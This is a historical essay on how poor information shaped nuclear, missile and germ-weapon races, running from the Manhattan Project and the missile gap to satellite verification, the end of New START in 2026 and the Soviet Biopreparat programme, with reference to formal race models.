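In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans expected to have any. He had no intelligence on the German project. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier.

The Germans knew much of the same physics but drew a different conclusion from it. According to Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Heisenberg found that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too large an industrial effort to complete during the war. The government dropped the idea in 1942, the same year the Americans moved from research to production, and left him to build a small test reactor.

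Gottstein, whose account is sympathetic to Heisenberg, says that Heisenberg was relieved to be spared a moral choice and had never calculated exactly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the Allied scientific investigation of the German project, thought instead that Heisenberg had not understood the physics of a bomb. In both accounts, the Germans were not close to having a bomb.

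Ignorance of each other's progress made the Americans hurry, because they imagined the Germans were slightly ahead, while the Germans felt no such urgency because they thought they were ahead themselves. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten German nuclear scientists at a country house called Farm Hall and secretly recorded them. Wellerstein finds that the scientists seem to have honestly believed that their work was far ahead of anyone else's and that the Allies would want to buy it. In early 1945, someone in Germany asked an agent secretly controlled by the FBI where the Americans were producing heavy water. By then the Americans had built huge reactors that used graphite instead of heavy water.

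General Leslie Groves, who headed the American-led Manhattan Project, encouraged this complacency. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris describes how Groves used captured German agents to send a false report in 1944. His security staff wanted to say that nobody in America was working on atomic energy. Groves had them describe a minor university effort instead, because he thought Berlin was more likely to believe it.

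Each side in this private race made its own guess about how capable its rival was, and both were badly wrong. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a private race, by contrast, both sides start with the same correct idea of how capable a rival is likely to be. Better information would probably have calmed the Americans and might have alarmed the Germans. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that Heisenberg later attributed the Nazi government's interest in nuclear physics to worry about an American bomb. But a more alarmed Germany would still have struggled to pay for the factories.

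### What the Americans did when the rival disappeared

Evidence that there was no German bomb accumulated over about eighteen months.

| Date | What the Allies learned or said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence could account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of large-scale industry | Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final |
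| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country "had been" in a serious race | The project continued |
| November 1944 | Goudsmit concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb | One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory |
| Spring 1945 | Allied troops seized the German scientists and their materials | The project continued towards a test in July |

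Groves's argument was reasonable at first. The British had found no evidence of a German project, which did not prove that none existed, and wrongly dismissing one would have been far worse than wrongly fearing one. But by this standard, almost no intelligence could have slowed the work before Germany surrendered.

The project had acquired another purpose. In September 1944, two months before Goudsmit reached his conclusion, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) that they might use the bomb against Japan. Rotblat later told Arjun Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb.

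Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt had helped start the project, and after the war he regretted his part in it. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that he said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Knowing this in 1939 might well have changed what he did. But by 1944 the United States had already built the factories, and it wanted to use the bomb in the war it was still fighting.

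The Manhattan Project shows that a leader can discover it has no rival and still continue at full speed. One case isn't enough to establish how often leaders would do this. It also leaves open whether the United States would have slowed down in peacetime, because the war with Japan gave the country a separate reason to hurry and there was no similar peacetime project to compare.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

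The project also faced the possibility of a disaster like those in the race models. Stafford and colleagues describe how Edward Teller, at secret meetings in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. The heat would make nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world.

The physicists concluded from their calculations that the reaction would not spread, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion released it. Some still worried until the first test. In a technical report completed a year after the test, Teller and two colleagues confirmed the result but called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

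Emery-Xu and colleagues say, without giving a source, that Teller privately urged the government to delay development for more calculations and tests. Like Stafford and colleagues, they partly blame fear of Germany for the decision to continue. That fear could explain why nobody stopped the project in 1942, but not why the test went ahead on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany had surrendered.

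It isn't clear that the physicists skipped any precautions, either. They studied the danger and judged it extremely small. But because of the secrecy, only people inside the project could check their reasoning, even though a mistake would have killed everyone outside it too.

### Bohr's argument for telling the Soviet Union

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had helped explain fission, fled occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and joined the British team on the project. He expected the bomb to start a race with the Soviet Union after the war. He set out how to prevent it in a July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, which he later published in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

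Bohr argued that any American advantage would be temporary, because simpler ways of making bomb material would soon appear. After that, he thought, only openness about science, industry and military preparations could protect against a secret race. No government would agree to so much unless every other government did the same. But all of them would be in danger, and their shared need for an agreement could give them a reason to cooperate. Bohr also believed that asking each government what it would concede was the only way to find out whether it was sincere.

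Bohr wanted to begin while the Soviet Union was still an ally and before anyone used the bomb. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that if the Americans waited until their preparations were well advanced, their offer might look like coercion. The first talks would need to cover only what each government would do if atomic energy fulfilled the promise that physicists already saw in it. He therefore wanted to start by offering some capability information, but not bomb designs, and then build up observability on both sides, though his complete scheme also included free access to scientific discoveries.

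Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, recounts Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. Churchill, busy preparing for the Normandy landings, barely let Bohr speak in May. Roosevelt was much friendlier in August. In September the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the project, kept it in "the utmost secrecy" and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. Churchill wrote that Bohr ought perhaps to be confined.

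The suspicion arose mainly because a Soviet physicist, Peter Kapitza, had invited Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had written his reply with the British secret service. According to *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Groves and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet. Roosevelt's own view is harder to tell. Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court judge who first took Bohr's ideas to him, said the president was impressed. But Bush records in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

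Churchill had serious reasons to refuse Bohr's proposal. An official approach would have confirmed to Stalin that the bomb was feasible and nearly ready, and Stalin could have promised openness without delivering it. However, the secret was worth less than Churchill supposed. Högselius and Klüppelberg describe in *Bomb Geographies* how Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. An official approach would therefore have told Stalin little that was new, and because his allies stayed silent, he knew they were hiding a weapon from him. Nobody can say whether he would have accepted Bohr's offer.

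### Why the Franck Report favoured a demonstration, or silence

In *The Franck Report* of June 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory made a related argument against a surprise atomic attack on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They thought a country that had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon would find it hard to persuade the world that it could be trusted to help abolish the weapon. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the Allied nations.

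The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years. Scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts, and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium in its vast territory. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Having more bombs would not make Americans safe, because an enemy that feared falling behind might be tempted to strike first.

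But if an agreement looked unlikely, Franck and colleagues thought the United States should consider not revealing the bomb at all, even through a demonstration. Other countries would then enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without being sure that the weapon worked. This is an early version of the information-hazard argument, though Franck and colleagues also saw that leaks could start the race anyway and that continued secrecy could arouse distrust.

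To make an agreement work, they wanted either to ration uranium ore or to track every pound of it. Rationing would require less trust but would rule out nuclear power. Tracking would allow power stations, but a state that broke the agreement might quickly turn its stocks into bombs.

The committee that advised President Truman on using the bomb reaffirmed on 21 June that there was no alternative, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. When the scientists asked to publish their report in 1946, the project's censors removed or changed several passages. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that some of these were purely political, including a warning that a surprise attack might make other nations see America as a new Germany. The secrecy used to protect know-how therefore also kept an argument about policy from the public.

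### What Hiroshima revealed, and what it did not

When the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, it revealed that an atomic bomb could work. That knowledge could change a rival's plans without teaching it how to build a bomb. If a bomb project costs a government 1 unit and a working bomb is worth 4 units to it, the project is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 25%. A government that had put the chance at 10% would have stayed out before Hiroshima but started a project afterwards.

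The recordings from Farm Hall show how much scientists could work out from the news. Heisenberg at first thought the announcement was a bluff, and *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that his first attempt to explain the bomb was completely wrong. But knowing that a bomb was possible gave him a reason to work out the answer, and about a week later, in a lecture to the other scientists there, he correctly calculated how much uranium-235 it needed. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, took this as proof that Heisenberg could have found the answer earlier had he tried.

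The American government published the Smyth Report that same month. According to its chapter list, the report covered plutonium production and two methods of separating uranium isotopes, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation. A rival could learn from it which methods had worked and avoid spending years on others. The report left out most of the engineering and did not mention implosion, the use of conventional explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates.

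Soviet spies supplied much of what the report omitted. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the implosion bomb before the United States had tested it, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Canada, also passed on secrets. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says both men acted without thought of financial gain.

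Even so, the know-how did not produce a bomb quickly. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Manhattan Project took three and a half years and that no country has done it faster. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima, even though it knew that a bomb was possible and had the Smyth Report and a stolen design. Gordin thinks the biggest delays came from a shortage of uranium, damaged industry and the competing needs of civilians. Groves had secretly arranged to control 97% of the world's known uranium, and according to Wellerstein, Groves considered ore even more important to the American monopoly than secrecy.

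This fits the estimate cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without the stolen design, the Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of August 1949. A stolen design saves time only if the project would otherwise have had to wait for one, so any such estimate depends on guessing how long Soviet physicists would have needed to solve the same problems while they waited for uranium.

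### The failure of international control

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto. The two governments never reached an agreement.

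The dispute over which step should come first was partly about whether each side could observe what the other was doing. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its project and open its territory while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before it could see whether Soviet work had stopped.

Even if both sides had complied perfectly with a ban, the Soviet Union would have been further from a bomb than the United States, because American engineers would still have known how to build one. Inspectors would also have learned where Soviet factories were, which would have been useful to the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger in other arms talks. But Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb whatever the terms.

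Not every supporter of international government wanted to share the know-how. Einstein thought the secret should go to a world government, not to the Soviet Union or the United Nations, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*.

Bohr concluded that openness had to come before control. In 1948 he urged George Marshall, the Secretary of State, to offer the world full mutual openness. He thought the offer would help even if the Soviet government refused, because a refusal would make it look unsure of its own cause. When nothing came of the proposal, he published his open letter in June 1950. Aaserud notes that Bohr refused to support a popular appeal to abolish nuclear weapons that year, because he believed any approach had to start with a full exchange of information.

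The main weakness of Bohr's proposal was that the Soviet Union would have had to give up far more than the United States. Bohr acknowledged that it would demand greater changes from countries that had built their societies in "temporary seclusion". The Soviet government relied on secrecy to control its own population and to hide its weakness from a stronger rival.

### Four years of monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, but it could not tell how long its monopoly would last. It had no agents in the Soviet Union. When the CIA later began dropping former Soviet citizens into the country, the Soviet authorities arrested and shot almost all of them immediately. After the war, Time reported rumours that Stalin had ordered a bomb to be built within two years and that the Russians had rays that could explode an atomic bomb from 12 miles away.

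Gordin collects the forecasts that Americans made.

| Forecaster | Date | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years with normal peacetime effort |
| Szilard | October 1945 | In about 6 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | In 5 years, or about 1951 |
| Compton | 1948 | No earlier than 1952, and possibly after 1970 |
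| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

All these forecasts predicted too late a date for the Soviet bomb, and people with more access to secrets tended to make the least accurate ones. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and understood how hard the engineering was. He was right about the obstacles but underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would force his economy to overcome them. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were.

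Forecasters also kept saying "five years" as time passed, often without saying whether they meant a first test or a useful stockpile. Their agreement looked reassuring, but they had reached the same figure by very different reasoning.

Some Americans considered preventive war. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally build atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them. The government never tried this, partly because it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and did not know where all the Soviet facilities were. An attack could also have led the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe, and many Americans would have found an unprovoked war abhorrent.

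The mistaken forecasts may also have helped keep the peace. In Bas and Coe's model, a state attacks only when a rival's weapon seems imminent. The Soviet bomb never seemed imminent to Washington, so by the time the danger was clear, it was too late to prevent. But any of the other reasons might have been enough on its own, so we cannot conclude from this case that poor information about Soviet capabilities prevented an attack.

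The Soviet government had to decide what to reveal under this threat. In November 1947, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin suggests that such hints were useful because they might deter an American attack. After its first real test, the Soviet Union concealed that it had a bomb, because it made more sense to keep quiet until it had a stockpile.

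### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the American lead suddenly looked much smaller. American officials began urgently debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October the government's scientific advisory committee, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against it. Truman overruled the committee and announced in January 1950 that work would go ahead.

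This is what the models of public races predict when a leader finds a rival close behind, and the timing strongly suggests that the test had an effect. But scientists had discussed a hydrogen bomb since 1942, and Teller had long wanted to build one. The decision is evidence that the Americans sped up, but it doesn't show that they took fewer precautions. Fuchs confessed to spying in the same month as the announcement, which was too late to have started the debate, but his confession added to fears that the Soviet Union already had American knowledge of fusion.

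Two members of the committee, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb before relying on it, and others could probably detect the test. The United States had just detected a much smaller Soviet explosion by monitoring from outside Soviet territory. Detecting tests would not have revealed research that stopped short of one, and Soviet physicists had already begun such research. Truman did not make the offer.

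## Missiles, satellites and germ weapons: what happened when rivals could or could not see

After 1949 the United States could detect a Soviet nuclear test from outside Soviet territory, but it couldn't count the missiles that might carry Soviet bombs. It greatly overestimated their number for about four years, until satellites began to photograph the Soviet Union. Within months, it cut its estimates sharply. This is one of the clearest cases of one side in a race suddenly learning how strong the other is.

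### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could reach the United States. Sputnik followed in October. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, traces the missile-gap scare to an American estimate in December that the Soviet missile programme might be a crash effort.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he declared that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and that June a CIA paper presented the claim as fact. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, though it still thought the Soviet Union could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

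By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet missile launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, which was already known, and rated four others as possible. CIA analysts calculated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been easy to detect. The Air Force thought the missiles existed but had not been found because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

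With so little coverage, neither side could prove its case. Suppose the Soviet Union had 160 launchers, eight at each of 20 sites scattered at random across the likely areas. If photographs covered a tenth of those areas, they would have a 12% chance of missing every site. If they covered half, the chance would be about one in a million.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph two of the suspected sites, and the flights over Soviet territory stopped. The next estimate, in August, contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

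The table gives the main estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the revised estimate of September 1961, which the State Department's historians published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
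|---|---|---|
| February 1960, most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, majority view | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, majority view | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 (mid-1961) | 91 |

The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs built in reply, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter say the dissenting footnotes served the services' short-term interests. With so little evidence, each service could believe what suited it. But even the CIA, which had less obvious reason to exaggerate, gave a figure of 150 for mid-1961, nearly 40 times too high.

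### What the satellites showed

President Eisenhower approved the CORONA photographic satellite in February 1958, according to the National Security Archive. It returned its first usable film in August 1960, and a mission launched that December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground.

By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. Several sites they had suspected earlier turned out to be empty.

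Two other sources supported the same conclusion. One was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, who reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was. Parkinson and Potter think his word alone would not have settled the matter.

The other source was an accident on 24 October 1960, when a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam. Secret informants later reported hundreds of dead and injured, but the Soviet government said only that the commander of its missile forces had died in an air crash. American analysts pieced the story together from a burst of flights to the test range and the three months without launches that followed. They learned that a better missile was on its way, which helped to explain why the Soviet Union had built so few of the older ones. Soviet commanders had been pressing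 to launch before the anniversary of the revolution, and technicians were repairing the rocket while it was full of fuel. This haste in a technology race clearly led to deaths, though only on the Soviet side.

The September estimate was still too high for 1961, but its forecast for mid-1963 was right. It also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Khrushchev had exaggerated his ability to attack the United States, but he could have devastated its allies.

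### Did the truth slow the American build-up?

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. In March 1961, two months after taking office, he asked Congress for money to speed up the land-based Minuteman and submarine-launched Polaris missiles. By September the main reason for hurrying had disappeared, but he did not reverse the decision.

By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, 1,000 of them Minutemen. A later American estimate, in the records of the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at only 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. President Johnson said much the same that year, citing satellite photographs.

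The photographs may still have limited the build-up. Gresham, in a popular history, writes that the head of the Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the United States built. Low estimates of Soviet strength would have helped McNamara resist such demands. But Congress might well have refused to pay for 10,000 missiles anyway, so this is weak evidence that the photographs kept the number down.

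The truth had so little effect partly because satellites could show only the current Soviet force, and a missile ordered in 1961 would face the force of 1965. In the reassuring estimate of September 1961, analysts still assumed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and judged that they could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Officials could accept every number in the estimate and still reasonably go on building. They also had contracts and campaign promises to keep, and many of them wanted a large lead for its own sake.

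Public information did not calm this lopsided race, although the race models imply that it should have. A newspaper columnist leaked the new estimate four days after its date, and in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a public speech that the United States was far ahead. Khrushchev had many medium-range missiles, and the next year he secretly sent some to Cuba, where they could reach American cities.

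Historians disagree about how far Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to make up for his shortage of ICBMs and how far he did it to protect the island from invasion. If the shortage mattered, exposing it may have helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. That would fit Stafford and colleagues' account of laggards that gamble.

The Soviet Union then built ICBMs faster than American analysts expected. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) describes the Soviet Union as unwilling to accept inferiority but showing no sign of trying to match American numbers. The next year the CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) forecast "some hundreds of launchers" by the end of the decade. In 1972 the two countries froze their ICBM launchers at existing levels, about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. By then American analysts could count launchers well using satellites,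 but satellites had not shown them how many the Soviet leaders would decide to build.

### From Open Skies to the 1972 agreements

Eisenhower had tried to get the same view of the Soviet Union with its consent. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. He presented this as protection against surprise attack. Khrushchev rejected the idea, later known as Open Skies, as a form of spying.

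The offer's terms were equal, but the Soviet Union had much more to lose. Anyone could already buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, while secrecy hid the location of targets in the Soviet Union and the weakness of its forces. Refusing did not protect these secrets for long, because less than a year later the first U-2 crossed Soviet territory at a height that Soviet fighters and missiles could not yet reach.

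Satellites were easier to accept. The Soviet Union had set the precedent with Sputnik, which passed over many countries without their permission and drew no serious protest from any government. It still objected to spy satellites in the early 1960s, but dropped the objection in 1963, when it had working ones of its own and each side had something to gain from not interfering with the other's satellites.

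The agreements of 1972 turned this habit into law. One limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the other froze the number of missile launchers. Both relied on "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites and other equipment that a country operates from outside its rival's territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. Soviet leaders accepted these terms 17 years after Khrushchev had rejected observation as espionage.

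The two sides also chose what to limit based partly on what satellites could see. A silo takes many months to dig and is easy to photograph, so they froze launchers. They did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, which a satellite can't count. The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Both could therefore comply with the launcher agreement while greatly increasing the number of targets they could hit.

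Poor observability was only part of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to ban multiple warheads. In 1970 the United States offered a ban if the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, which it was known to oppose. The Soviet Union offered to ban production but not testing. The Americans had already done most of their testing and the Soviets had not, so each proposal favoured the side that made it.

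### The end of treaty flights and inspections

Countries in Europe and North America revived Eisenhower's proposal after the Cold War, signing the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002, and its members flew more than 1,500 missions. Any member could obtain the pictures from any flight, which mattered most to countries without spy satellites.

The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, after complaining that the remaining members would not promise to keep their photographs from the Americans. The treaty still applies to the other members, but it no longer allows flights over either of the two largest nuclear powers. Both still have satellites, so they probably lost little militarily, but they gave up evidence they could show to allies and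 to each other without revealing what their satellites could do.

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ended on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Most of the monitoring under the treaty had stopped years earlier.

| What the treaty provided | What it added to satellites | When it stopped |
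|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 inspections a year | Inspectors could check how many warheads a chosen missile carried | 2020 |
| Regular exchanges of data | Each side declared the number and location of its weapons | 2023 |
| A ban on interfering with satellites or hiding from them | Legal protection for each side's own monitoring | February 2026 |
| Limits on deployed weapons | A standard against which to judge what satellites saw | February 2026 |

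The inspections first stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to them. The official reason, according to *FACTBOX* (2026) from the Russian state news agency TASS, was that Western sanctions had made it so hard for Russian inspectors to travel that only the Americans could have carried out inspections. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Again, a state feared what an enemy might do with what inspectors learned, though Russia also had an obvious interest in punishing the Americans for helping Ukraine.

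Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, and for three years each relied mainly on its own intelligence to check whether the other was doing so. Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't show whether a missile that used to carry one warhead now carries three. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates that each side has about 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 of them deployed on long-range systems. Either side could therefore load some of its stored warheads onto existing missiles, and the other might struggle to see how many. The treaty never limited those stored warheads, but its inspections would have made it riskier to load them in secret.

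Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which has a much smaller but fast-growing arsenal and refuses to join. The day after New START expired, Russia's presidential spokesman said that both sides saw a need to start talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). He dismissed an informal extension. The two countries did agree to restore high-level military contact, which they had suspended in 2021.

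The talks had still not begun by late November 2026. *Рябков* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, quotes the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as saying on 20 October that there was no bilateral dialogue with Washington. On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in China and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Trump said afterwards that he loved the concept of limits but found them very hard to negotiate, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The next day Ryabkov called the meeting a possible starting point but saw no reason to expect formal talks soon, according to *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

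Satellite observation made limits possible in 1972 because both governments wanted them. In 2026 the two governments could still see much of each other's forces, but the agreements that relied on satellites had ended.

### Do satellites prevent wars?

If being seen discourages countries from attacking, those with reconnaissance satellites should get into fewer serious conflicts. Early and Gartzke (2021) test this in *Spying from Space*, using data on pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. For each pair, they look at whether the potential attacker, the potential target or both had such satellites, and whether the two had a military dispute with high casualties.

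Such disputes were significantly less likely when either country had satellites, and especially when both did. Early and Gartzke say in an article for the Lowy Institute that the finding holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

Their explanation is that satellites, unlike most spying, work even when the target knows about them. A government can arrest a spy or change a stolen code once it finds out, but it can't easily hide an army from a satellite. An attacker that knows its preparations are visible loses the advantage of surprise, and a country that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to strike first out of fear.

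Satellites also help their owner find targets, so it is less obvious why they should make it less likely to attack. Early and Gartzke argue that an open and lasting advantage tends to produce concessions instead of war, because both sides know the owner would do better in a fight and the weaker side gives way. But the owner of a secret advantage must use it before the other side finds out. If they are right, part of the peace they measure may consist of weaker countries accepting worse terms.

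The main difficulty is that countries with spy satellites differed from others in many ways. For most of the period they were few, rich and powerful, and most of them had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both acquired satellites in the early 1960s and never fought a major war against each other, but they also had thousands of nuclear warheads. A statistical model can separate the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons only if the data include enough pairs of countries with one but not the other, and there were few such pairs. In addition, no country had a spy satellite before 1960, so anything else that made war less common in later decades could look like an effect of satellites.

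A stronger test would compare disputes in the months after a failed satellite mission with disputes in the months after a successful one. Early satellites often failed at launch or returned no film, and these failures had little to do with how hostile a country's rivals were. There might be too few serious disputes to show a clear difference, but any difference would be much harder to attribute to other causes.

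Early and Gartzke also expected large conventional wars to become even rarer as commercial satellite pictures spread. In the winter of 2021–22, such pictures showed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine and newspapers printed them for months, but Russia still invaded. One war does not refute a claim about averages, but this one shows that an attacker may go ahead without surprise if it expects to win quickly, and that people who see the same forces can disagree about whether the threat is a bluff.

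The study is about war, so it says nothing about whether satellites make a technology race less reckless.

### Germ weapons: restraint that nobody could see

Biological weapons programs are hard to observe. Their laboratories and production plants look like ordinary buildings in satellite images. A laboratory that grows bacteria for war can look much like one that grows them for vaccines, and a weapons plant can pass for a drug factory.

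In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His government thought it could give them up without waiting for other countries, because nuclear weapons already deterred attack and germs were unreliable on the battlefield. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

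The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories disguised as a civilian drug enterprise. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to make some germs resistant to antibiotics.

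Many of them seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. The American historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ weapons programme. He suggests that it may have hoped the Soviet Union would waste money trying to keep up.

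When a government cannot see whether a rival has stopped a weapons programme, even a modest suspicion can be enough to keep its own going. Suppose a secret programme costs a government 1 unit and is worth 4 if the rival has one too, but only 0.5 if the rival has stopped. The government will carry on if it thinks there is more than a 14% chance that the rival is cheating. Nixon could destroy every American germ bomb and still leave the Soviet estimate above that level, because the Soviet Union had no way to check.

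Suppose instead that the programme is worth 2 when the rival has stopped, because an advantage over a disarmed enemy is valuable. The government will then carry on whatever it believes, and seeing the rival's empty laboratories would not stop it. Parts of the Soviet story fit this version better. The Soviet programme began long before 1969, so fear of a hidden American one cannot explain its origin. Soviet biologists had also found that they could get money for modern genetics by promising new weapons, and officials whose careers depended on the programme had a strong incentive to believe in an American threat.

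A Soviet delegation's tour of former American germ weapons sites in December 1991 gave mixed evidence on the two explanations. Alibek, who was a member, wrote that he found the sites converted or abandoned and realised that the American programme really had ended. He said his superiors still wanted a report that it had not. The visit changed the mind of one well-informed official but not his institution's position. Alibek wrote this account in a memoir after changing sides, so it deserves some caution.

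The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk began on 2 April 1979, when spores escaped from one of the programme's military plants. At least 66 people died. Emery-Xu and colleagues' August 2023 draft misdates the leak to April 1982 and puts the deaths at over 100. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, they also write that Soviet biologists gave fear of an American advance as a reason for putting performance before safety. That would fit the race models, but it does not show that rivalry caused this leak. Former officials have blamed a missing air filter.

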